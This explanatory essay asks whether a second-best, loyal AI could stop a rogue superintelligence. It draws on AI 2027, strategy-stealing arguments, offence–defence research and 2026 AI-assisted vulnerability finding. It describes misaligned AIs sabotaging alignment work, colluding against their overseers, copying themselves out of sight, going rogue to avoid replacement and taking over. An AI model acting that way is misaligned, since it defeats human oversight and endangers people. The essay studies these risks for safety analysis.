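# Can the Second-Best AI Defend Against a Rogue Superintelligence?

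## What is the question, and why does the second-best AI matter?

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from physics to politics. Nobody has built one yet, but several AI companies are trying to. Some AI safety researchers study what would happen if a company succeeded and its superintelligence did not behave as the company wanted.

An AI is aligned if it has the goals and restraint its developers intended, and misaligned if it lacks them. Developers cannot write these goals in directly, so they train a neural network on examples and rewards and watch how it behaves. Good behaviour in training may still come from goals that nobody wanted. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint article by forecasters who think superintelligence may come within a decade and two sceptics who expect AI to spread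 gradually, as electricity did. Both camps consider alignment an unsolved problem and expect AIs to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss.

A rogue AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and resists correction. In a takeover, an AI or a group of AIs gains control of the world against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. That would require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and power large enough to achieve complete world domination. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), compares this to being the only country with nuclear weapons, which would win any conflict where it was willing to use them. The United States was that country for four years after 1945 but did not take over the world, which Alexander attributes to restraint that a rogue AI might not share.

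People facing a rogue superintelligence would have other AIs to advise and arm them, though many takeover stories include only the superintelligence and humanity. The second-best AI is the most capable AI other than the rogue one and its copies. It is the main candidate for a defending AI, one that people use to prevent, detect or fight a takeover. It might come from a rival company or country, or be an older model from the company that built the rogue one. If its help makes a large difference, the outcome may depend more on the gap between the best AI and the second-best than on the gap between AI and unaided humans.

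### The scenario *AI 2027*

The best-known recent takeover story is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It has had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their median dates ran from 2028 to 2035. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AIs to speed up its own AI research. Its leading Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays close behind. In September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. An older model, Agent-3, notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage.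 Researchers write a memo, someone leaks it, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which gains influence by giving superb advice and lobbying well. DeepCent's new AI understands exactly what Agent-5 is doing, but it is misaligned too, and the two AIs strike a deal at the expense of the humans on both sides. They present it to their governments as a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI will replace them both. In 2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against carrying on. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut it down. OpenBrain goes back to older models for its research and trains a new, less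 capable one that has to reason in English, so that people can read its thoughts. The company loses its lead, then regains it after the US government gives it most of its domestic competitors' computing power. Here too, DeepCent's AI offers to betray China, but the American AI is aligned and reports the whole conversation to the White House. Humanity survives, with a small American committee in control of the AIs.

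In both endings, then, the Chinese AI betrays the country that built it, and people are saved in the slowdown ending because the strongest AI is loyal. *AI 2027* contains no case of an aligned runner-up holding off a stronger rogue, but a later scenario from the same group does. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are one month behind OpenBrain, and one of them builds an aligned AI, Elara-3. Agent-4 also fights back by letting Chinese hackers steal it, allying itself with DeepCent's AI and later leaking its own parameters to the world, after which more than a dozen governments begin to use it. The rogue AIs still put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and they negotiate a deal that leaves humans the Earth and a quarter of space.

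That better result depends on more than the narrow race, because the later scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo also admits that the original slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to switch it off. These scenarios are stories, useful for seeing which assumptions affect the outcome. The group recommends something different, a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that under that agreement, multiple companies in multiple countries would approach superintelligence slowly.

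### Two views of what it takes to win

On the absolute view, an AI far enough above humans wins regardless of what else exists. The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* treats this as almost true by definition, since something more intelligent than all humans can decide what happens even if they oppose it. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues from hardware instead, noting that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire and that computers can have far larger working memories than brains. An AI with the full range of human abilities would keep those advantages, so it should drastically outperform people.

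The relative view accepts all of this but denies that it settles the matter. On this view, a rogue AI could take over only if it were far more capable than humans and their best AIs combined. The second-best AI also runs on transistors, so the advantage over neurons largely cancels out, and what remains is any difference in the two AIs' abilities and the resources behind them. Supporters of the absolute view can reply that the defense still depends on slow humans, who have to believe the defending AI's warning and approve its plan, and that the stronger AI may have moves the weaker one would not understand until too late.

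Let *R* be the ability of the rogue AI, *H* that of unaided people, and *D* that of people working with the best AIs they can use. On the absolute view, a takeover becomes possible once *R* is far enough above *H*; on the relative view, once *R* is far enough above *D*. Treating ability as one number is a simplification, since an AI may be brilliant at hacking and poor at running a factory.

Suppose a rogue AI escapes from its developer and starts searching the software of banks, power grids and data centres for flaws to exploit. Imagine the same AI in three worlds.

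In one scenario, people have no AI of their own. Human engineers read code while thousands of copies of the rogue AI read it far faster. People who hold either view expect the humans to lose.

In another case, the defenders have an AI three months behind the leader. One way to measure that gap is by the length of software task each AI can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. *AI 2027* cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that this length had doubled about every four months from 2024. At that pace, an AI three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader can. It could already have gone through the same software and found many of the same flaws. On the absolute view the defenders still lose, because the rogue AI needs only the flaws that their AI missed, but on the relative view either side could win.

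In the last world, their AI is three years behind. That is nine doublings, so the tasks it can complete are about one five-hundredth as long as the rogue AI's. It may have impressed people when it was released, but it adds little against this opponent. The two views therefore agree again, which means their dispute is about close races.

Alexander argues that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, would be no real check on a superintelligence. In 2025 he estimated that they were a year or two behind the leading companies, though by late 2026 the gap was down to months. The intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*, a period in which AI improves AI so fast that years of normal progress happen in months or less, lasts only a year or two. By the time the leaders passed human level, the open models would be only somewhat better than those of 2025. His argument depends on how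 far the other AIs are behind the leader and how fast the leader is improving.

### Time is not the same as ability

An AI that is "three months behind" needs three months to reach the level the best AI has now. This calendar lead is different from the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the two AIs at one moment. People often use the lead as a stand-in for the gap, but that works only while the speed of progress stays roughly constant.

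*AI 2027* shows how a short lead in time can be a large lead in progress. It tracks a research multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. In June 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 10. By August it is 25, while DeepCent, "two months behind", has just reached 10. At a multiplier between 10 and 25, two months of research yields as much algorithmic progress as 20 to 50 months at the ordinary human pace, so OpenBrain is roughly two to four years ahead by that measure. DeepCent will probably need more than two months to reach OpenBrain's August level, since it has less computing power and moves at about half OpenBrain's pace. In September OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50, about a year of progress every week, and its executives still say that DeepCent is just two months behind.

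A rival can also be far behind in time but close in capability. Research has diminishing returns and perhaps, eventually, hard limits. If the leader were stuck near such a limit, a rival might need a year to catch up yet be almost as capable throughout that time.

According to a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, the first self-improving AI can pull away from everyone else only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over its closest competitor. He says training a successor commonly takes three to six months. At that pace, a three-month lead allows one round of improvement at most. If capability doubled every few days, the same lead would allow dozens.

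### What would have to be true for the defence to work

Millidge looks at the problem from the perspective of an AI that wants to rule the world. Its task would be easier with a long lead, fast self-improvement, and a quick way to turn intelligence into power, such as a cyberattack on rival labs. The defenders need roughly the opposite. People can stop a rogue superintelligence with the help of the second-best AI only if five conditions hold.

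1. The capability gap is small enough. The defending AI has to be able to notice what the rogue AI is doing and understand enough of it to respond.
2. Defence is feasible at that gap. This depends on the offence–defence balance: how much a defender must spend, or how capable it must be, to stop an attacker of a given strength. The balance may differ from field to field. Protecting a population from an engineered virus could be much harder than making one, or it could be easier than *AI 2027* assumes, as Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues.
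3. People deploy the defences in time. A design for a better vaccine or a safer chip protects nobody until someone makes it. In the 2026 scenario the AIs agree on new chips that would enforce their treaty, and then need nearly a year to manufacture enough of them.
4. The defending AI is loyal. DeepCent's AI was capable enough to see through Agent-5 and chose to join it. When AIs secretly work together against the people who rely on them to check one another, researchers call it collusion, and it can leave people worse off than having no second AI, because they trust the one they have.
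5. People can act on its help. Agent-3 did raise the alarm about Agent-4, and in the race ending the committee voted to carry on regardless.

How far the defending AI can lag behind the rogue one depends on the balance between offence and defence. It can succeed from a long way behind if defence is much easier than attack, but even an equal may fail if attack is much easier. Disloyalty or disbelief is harder to make up for, because making the defending AI more capable does not by itself fix either.

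Researchers can already measure some of this. Benchmarks give a fair picture of the gap between released models. Cybersecurity provides evidence about attack and defence, because both sides already use AI. It also shows how long organisations take to install a fix once they have one. Loyalty is harder to measure. Tests can catch a model misbehaving, but a model that passes may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Experiments can also show how well people, or weaker AIs, supervise more capable systems. All of these measurements come from AIs well short of superintelligence, and it is uncertain how far they would apply to a superintelligent one.

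The gap between the best and second-best AI is harder to judge than public information suggests. *AI 2027* depicted one dominant American company, but in December 2026 the strongest public models come from three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. The rogue AI and the second-best AI might therefore both be unreleased models, in which case the published scores would not describe either of them.

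## If the two AIs were equally capable, who would win?

Suppose a rogue AI has escaped from one company, and another company has an AI that is just as able in every field and loyal to the people who use it. One side may still be stronger, because it runs more copies, owns more factories or has less to protect. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than humans could still win if they came to outnumber humans and command more resources. Here, numbers and resources seem to favour the defenders, at least at the start, when people own almost everything.

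### Copying the rogue AI's strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this intuition into an argument. Imagine that humans with aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group copies whatever the misaligned AI does to gain influence. All 100 players have equal resources and the same plan, so none of them should expect to do better than the others. Each ends up with about 1% of the influence over the future, which leaves humans with 99%.

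The argument depends on the assumption that any strategy a misaligned AI can use to gain influence has an equally effective counterpart for humans with similar resources. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources as ruthlessly as they can, and they behave identically until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes something valuable. An equally good plan has to exist for humans, and their AIs have to be able to find it, but they don't have to wait and copy the misaligned AI.

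Jessica Taylor had already proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's game, players compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses an action, and everyone's actions, along with an unknown fact about the world, determine the players' shares, which are never negative and always add up to 1. The rules are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

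Suppose one coalition has at least *k*/(*k*+1) of the players, where *k* is a whole number, and everyone else forms a rival coalition. The large coalition can split into *k* teams the size of the rival, perhaps with a few players left over. Each team uses the rival's strategy but randomizes independently. By symmetry, the rival and each of the *k* teams have the same expected share, *x*. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so *x* is at most 1/(*k*+1), which leaves the large coalition an expected share of at least *k*/(*k*+1). Setting *k* = 99 gives Christiano's 99%.

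The proof also addresses spying. Only members of the same team have to coordinate in secret, and no team is larger than the rival, so the coalition's size needn't make it harder to prevent leaks. The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with half the players can secure half the prize, but one with slightly less than two-thirds may still get no more than half. Minorities have no useful guarantee. In a game Taylor describes, the prize is split among those who chose the most popular action, and a majority that secretly agrees on a random action takes nearly everything. Humans would therefore lose the proof's protection if a rogue AI ever held most of the world's resources.

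Applied to a contest with a rogue AI, the argument has these premises:

- The prize is fixed, so nobody can destroy part of the future.
- The rules treat everyone alike, and a plan that works for a machine works just as well for people.
- Humans hold a large majority of resources, in portions similar to the rogue AI's.
- They know the rogue AI's strategy or can devise one as good.
- They have aligned AIs that can carry it out.
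- They are willing to carry it out, and they care about their long-run share of influence above everything else.

Taylor was unsure how copying would work outside the game. In the game, an action has the same meaning whoever takes it, but in the real world a good move depends on where a player is and what it owns. People would need to copy the rogue AI's way of turning its situation into a plan, and it is not obvious how they could infer that from its behaviour. This is even harder if the rogue AI has hidden its existence, because the other 99% of the world does not know that it has an opponent.

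Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption can fail, and considers the difficulty of alignment the most important. If people can build clever AIs but cannot make them loyal, then building a cleverer AI is a good strategy only for someone who shares that AI's goals. We can set this problem aside for now by assuming that the defending AI is loyal, but several others remain.

People are fragile because they need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and because nobody can restore them from a backup. A rogue AI could threaten to cause a famine and lose little by doing so, whereas the same threat from humans would not deter it.

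The prize may not be fixed, either. Suppose a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources builds a weapon that would destroy everything, and demands half the future in exchange for not using it. If people refuse, they keep 99% if the AI is bluffing and get nothing if it isn't. Once they think it is more likely than not to carry out the threat, giving it half looks like the better deal. They could build the same weapon and make their own threat, but they would be risking 99% to gain the last 1%, so the AI would have little reason to believe them.

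Finally, people do not act only to maximise their long-run influence. Some care little about the distant future, some would refuse to do terrible things even to win, and Christiano worries that others will hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Carlsmith adds a failure that could occur even if everyone's AIs were aligned. A "locust-like" agent, which only wants to grow, might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wants the galaxy for something else, even paperclips, cannot do the same without destroying what they were competing for. This worry concerns the very long run. One commenter on the talk guessed there was an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space. For a takeover of Earth, human fragility and threats of destruction are more serious problems.

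### What if both sides get the new technology?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes an argument related to Christiano's, but about specific weapons rather than resources in general. In July 2025 he accepted, for the sake of argument, the fast progress and misaligned superintelligence of *AI 2027*, but disputed its race ending. In that ending, the leading AI's economic and destructive powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Buterin argues that since medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, that civilisation should also be able to do something about a virus.

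In the scenario, the final AI, Consensus-1, uses biological weapons that spread unnoticed before they become deadly. Vitalik points to three kinds of defense already in development. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light can clean indoor air. Continuous testing can alert people within hours of an infection and detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment. New treatments that strengthen the immune system could work against many diseases at once and be easier to make locally than Covid vaccines were.

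He guesses that better air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by a factor of 3 and a simple immune boost by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. After an 18-fold reduction, each case would cause at most one more, and the outbreak would stop growing. Multiplying these rough guesses assumes that each measure works just as well once the others are in place. Unlike measles, an intelligent attacker would plan around any defence it knew about.

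Equipping the world's buildings could take decades at the pace of 2025. Vitalik answers that construction in the scenario is much faster. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters by then. This is his central argument, and it is a good objection to the story as written, because a critic can't assume extremely fast construction for the attacker alone.

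He thinks a full biological war would still be extremely dangerous, and his calculation does not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules). But he thinks making attacks likely to fail even partly would help a lot, because an AI already in a powerful position would have much to lose from a botched attack.

That deterrent would be weaker against a desperate AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI expecting its developers to delete it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a model facing replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning.

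Vitalik says he is more optimistic about software than many experts. A superhuman bug finder that only attackers have would be a disaster, but if developers have one too, they can run it before each release until attackers eventually have nothing left to find. He expects bugs to persist in unimportant software and where it is hard to work out what people want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than humans cannot write code without such bugs, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. His argument works only if those copies are on the defenders' side and people replace their old software and hardware in time. Recent experience in cybersecurity gives some evidence on both conditions.

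The remaining weapon is persuasion. If an AI convinced people they were safe, nobody would build these defences. Vitalik wants a less uniform media environment and personal AIs that run on people's own devices and warn them about manipulation. Anyone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI almost as capable. Getting everyone to adopt these AIs quickly would be hard, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs.

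Kokotajlo (2025) answered the essay point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were already encouraging in some users. He meant that a defence can be possible, and even easy, without anyone building it beforehand.

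Vitalik lists three preconditions for protecting more than a small community of hobbyists. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once. It also must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to make the effort. He thinks the first precondition could go either way, since governments may choose locally developed systems or get lazy and all depend on one contractor.

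These preconditions explain why he prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. Hunting threats everywhere requires a central power with universal surveillance, and a rogue AI that captured this power could use it as a weapon. Clean air and secure software are much harder to turn against the people they protect. For the same reason, he wants AI capabilities spread widely and considers one dominant AI a danger even if its builders mean well. Kokotajlo also worries about a single dominant AI, but does not generally prefer armour. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that misalignment can perhaps be tolerated in weaker AIs but not in the strongest.

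### Does growth on both sides help the defender?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender increase their investments in the same proportion. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. Many earlier writers described the balance by a single ratio. For example, if it takes $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence, then $6 million will overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, this growth helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

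For example, a country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, since the enemy can walk around the end. Spending twice as much would close the gap and make the country far more than twice as safe. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of this when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

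Software works similarly, according to an account of the same idea in War on the Rocks. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and two equally capable AIs each independently find any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each AI finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Two AIs trained in similar ways would also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender further.

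So making both sides more capable can first make the world more dangerous and later make it safer. Even if the defender finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker in this example has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. The defender needs to find about 99.9% to push that chance below 10%, so finding nearly all the flaws is not very reassuring if a single one is enough to cause a disaster.

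Not every kind of conflict follows this pattern, either. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms might, but missile defence probably does not. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is more pessimistic and argues that as threats multiply, the cost of defence grows much faster than the cost of attack. An attacker can concentrate on whatever the defender has neglected, and preparing for several pandemics at once costs more than starting them. On this view, if even one cheap, civilisation-ending technology had no practical defence, spreading AI widely for defence would backfire. The only remedy would be for governments to monopolise the most powerful AI, which is the concentration of power that Vitalik fears. The disagreement is largely about whether such a technology exists, and neither essay settles it.

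History is of limited help here. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe discusses the argument that death rates from war show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. O'Keefe finds this interesting but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure how easy it is to attack, since countries may avoid wars because attacks have become so destructive. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* draws on the same security literature to argue that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance. Anti-ballistic missiles, for instance, are defensive but can make a nuclear standoff less stable. The essay grants that biotechnology is partly an exception and that some work on defences there is very promising.

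### Why an equal defender might still lose

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks whether good AIs would protect people from bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes imagines that a careful group builds a helpful AGI and a careless group later loses control of another. He doubts that having the helpful one would be enough to protect people.

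The rogue AI would have less to protect. The defenders have to keep billions of people alive, along with the farms, water systems and power grids they depend on. The rogue AI could let all of that collapse if it kept a few computers and robots to rebuild with, however slowly. A helpful AGI also waits for permission. A power company or an army may refuse to let it into their systems, and the measures most likely to work, such as controlling who may run powerful AI anywhere in the world, go well beyond what most voters and governments would accept. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's post, republished as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, recommended Byrnes's essay for its discussion of nuclear weapons, which people have already built and aimed at each other.

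The difference in needs is smaller than it looks, because a rogue AI needs chips and electricity. Until it has its own factories and power stations, it depends on the civilisation it would be attacking, and a catastrophe that came too early could destroy the AI too. Byrnes's argument is strongest once a small robot workforce can maintain the machines without people.

The Existential Risk Observatory's "single domain theorem" is another argument for pessimism: if the attacker can win in just one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is close to a tautology, but it corrects a common view of safety, in which defensive measures are like slices of Swiss cheese and each slice covers holes in the one before. That view works when every attack has to pass all the checks. Three independent checks that each stop 80% of attacks will together let through fewer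 than 1%. But when the attacker can choose between separate routes, a strong defence on one does not protect the others, just as good software security does nothing against a biological virus. If each of five routes independently holds with a probability of 95%, the chance that all five hold is only 77%.

The answer then depends on whether any single field is enough for the attacker to win. The Observatory rates biology as strongly favouring attackers today, though it calls its ratings speculative. Biology also comes closest to meeting the theorem's condition, because a disease can spread without an army. But killing many people would not by itself give an AI control, and an AI that could not yet run the economy alone would still have to deal with the survivors.

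Law also handicaps the defending AI, because the people who operate it can go to prison and a loyal AI respects the limits they work under. A rogue AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, hire people with stolen money and lie to everyone involved. The Observatory describes five legal forms that a defending AI might take, each modelled on an existing institution.

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limits |
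|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few powers outside those systems |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers on a state's territory | Has to wait for a crime and stop at the border |
| Army | Act abroad under the laws of war | Normally may not act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to escalation |
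| Sovereign | Take any action the constitution allows, as the government or its closest adviser | Needs a political mandate, and disaster follows if it is misaligned |

If a rogue AI could gain power entirely through legal means, such as persuasion and business deals, an AI police force would never have grounds to act. The company that owns the AI might also object to intervention, either because it doesn't believe the AI is dangerous or because it wants the AI to take over, and then nobody could lawfully stop the AI before it committed a crime. Legislatures could give defending AIs more freedom, but the Observatory warns that such rules might threaten citizens and would be hard to pass before the public took the danger seriously.

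Kokotajlo raises a different problem, that surviving an attack is not the same as winning a war. He accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including the biological one, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But even if France had unhackable power stations and clean air, and its population survived, Consensus-1 would still command the robot armies and factories of the United States and China, and France would have to defeat them. In his words, the rogue AIs would be "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". If the two sides' AIs were equally capable, the rogue AIs would still have more resources.

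Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in that discussion, noted that Vitalik's precondition about local control is meant to prevent this situation, because no single AI would command all the forces. Finnveden doubted that AI police could match a national military but thought a government might buy military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo replied that the US government in the scenario would not accept the delay, since it is racing China and believes it can trust its AI. Buying from several companies would also help little if their AIs colluded.

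Defences also have to come from someone other than the attacker. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs do nearly all the research, so they could decline to invent the one device that would stop them, or build a bad version. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, suggested asking the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for theirs, and treating any good idea the AI left out as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thought the rogue AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and omit only those that mattered, and that people would never agree on whether the omissions were suspicious. Davidson's test would be much stronger if an equally capable AI from an independent developer produced the comparison list.

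### What resources can and cannot make up for

The defenders usually start with far more resources than the rogue AI. The Observatory mentions money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities. People also own the data centres, so they can run many more copies of their AI than the rogue AI can run of itself.

The Observatory gives a fictional example in which a logistics AI, LogiCore-7, passes its safety tests and then secretly copies parts of itself into other companies' systems. An outside security agency notices strange encrypted traffic, independent monitors notice that the AI is using too much computing power, and both reports reach a crisis centre. People isolate the servers before the AI can spread further. The example assumes that LogiCore-7 leaves visible traces and moves slowly enough for people to meet and respond. But it shows why public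 cooperation matters, since no single organisation sees enough to be sure.

Much of this advantage disappears if people discover the rogue AI late. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI already has the government's trust, the best data centres and a growing army of robots. An AI in that position has lawful resources and public credibility, so the people trying to stop it may look like criminals.

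When people hold most of the resources, they can overcome a large advantage for the attacker. A rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources can beat defenders with the other 99% only if each dollar it spends on attack defeats $99 spent on defence. That seems unlikely in a conventional war, where an invader needs its own vehicles, fuel and factories. Money can also buy sensors, air filters, food stocks, spare transformers and more copies of the defending AI to search for flaws. Once in place, these measures reduce the attacker's freedom to pick the weakest target. Spending does not loosen legal limits, but a parliament can, ideally before the emergency.

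More resources hardly reduce other asymmetries. Shelters and vaccines make people safer, but people, unlike AIs, cannot be restored from backups. Wealth does not help against a credible threat to destroy everything, and may make the threat more effective, since the richer side has more to lose. If some cheap weapon has no workable defence, spending a hundred times more than the attacker will not produce one, and people would have to stop anyone from building the weapon. If the AIs are equally capable, defenders who hold most of the world's resources should be more likely to win a long contest of research and industry. They are in most danger from a sudden attack in a field where the defence does not work or is not yet in place, which at present is most likely to be biology.

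## What has happened in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same AI?

Cybersecurity is the one field where people can compare AI-assisted attack and defence using real events, because attackers and defenders already use AI, often the same models. Vitalik expects attackers to run out of flaws to exploit if defenders have equally good AI and people replace old software in time. In 2026 defenders got the better AI first, and most of the trouble came from delays in fixing and updating software.

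### The steps between a flaw and a safe computer

Large programs contain mistakes, and those that let an outsider read or control things that should be off limits are called vulnerabilities. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of turning the mistake into access. The research group Epoch AI stresses in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills. An AI can improve at one much faster than at the other.

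Defenders have more to do than attackers. They have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and ship it in a new version of the program, which doesn't protect users until they install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit before that happens.

### Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. The company withheld it from the public but gave it to about 50 partners, including Microsoft and Cisco, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. This is the closest thing so far to a real trial of a defending AI with a head start.

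Finding flaws became much easier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two releases earlier. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

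It is less clear how much of this was due to a cleverer model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching much harder, and Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen, although The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* points out that no human team could have found so many so quickly.

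Mythos found far less in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose code people and AIs had already searched many times for vulnerabilities. It reported five vulnerabilities, but after hours of checking, the maintainers confirmed only one, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. This fits Vitalik's argument, since repeated searching seems to have left little for a stronger AI to find.

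Firefox is a less reassuring case than curl. In November, seven months after Mythos arrived, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 unknown vulnerabilities in it, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may be in code written since then, and different tools find different flaws. But a browser is far larger than curl, and a defender with a weaker AI than the attacker's should worry most about flaws like these, which remain after its own AI has searched.

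### Checking and fixing still wait for people

Earlier in the year, Claude found its first bug in Firefox. By the time Anthropic researchers had validated it and reported it to Mozilla, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical severity. By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

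By November the queue was much longer. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total in the two months since Garrity's previous count and marked only 15 more as fixed.

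These figures make Glasswing look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers have fixed, whether or not they answered the report. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone. Still, 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws reported.

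A long queue is less alarming if much of it is unimportant. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier review, compared Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. By 8 October Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that Stenberg had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six had low severity. Somebody has to read all of these reports to find the few that matter, and at curl the people who do so also maintain the program.

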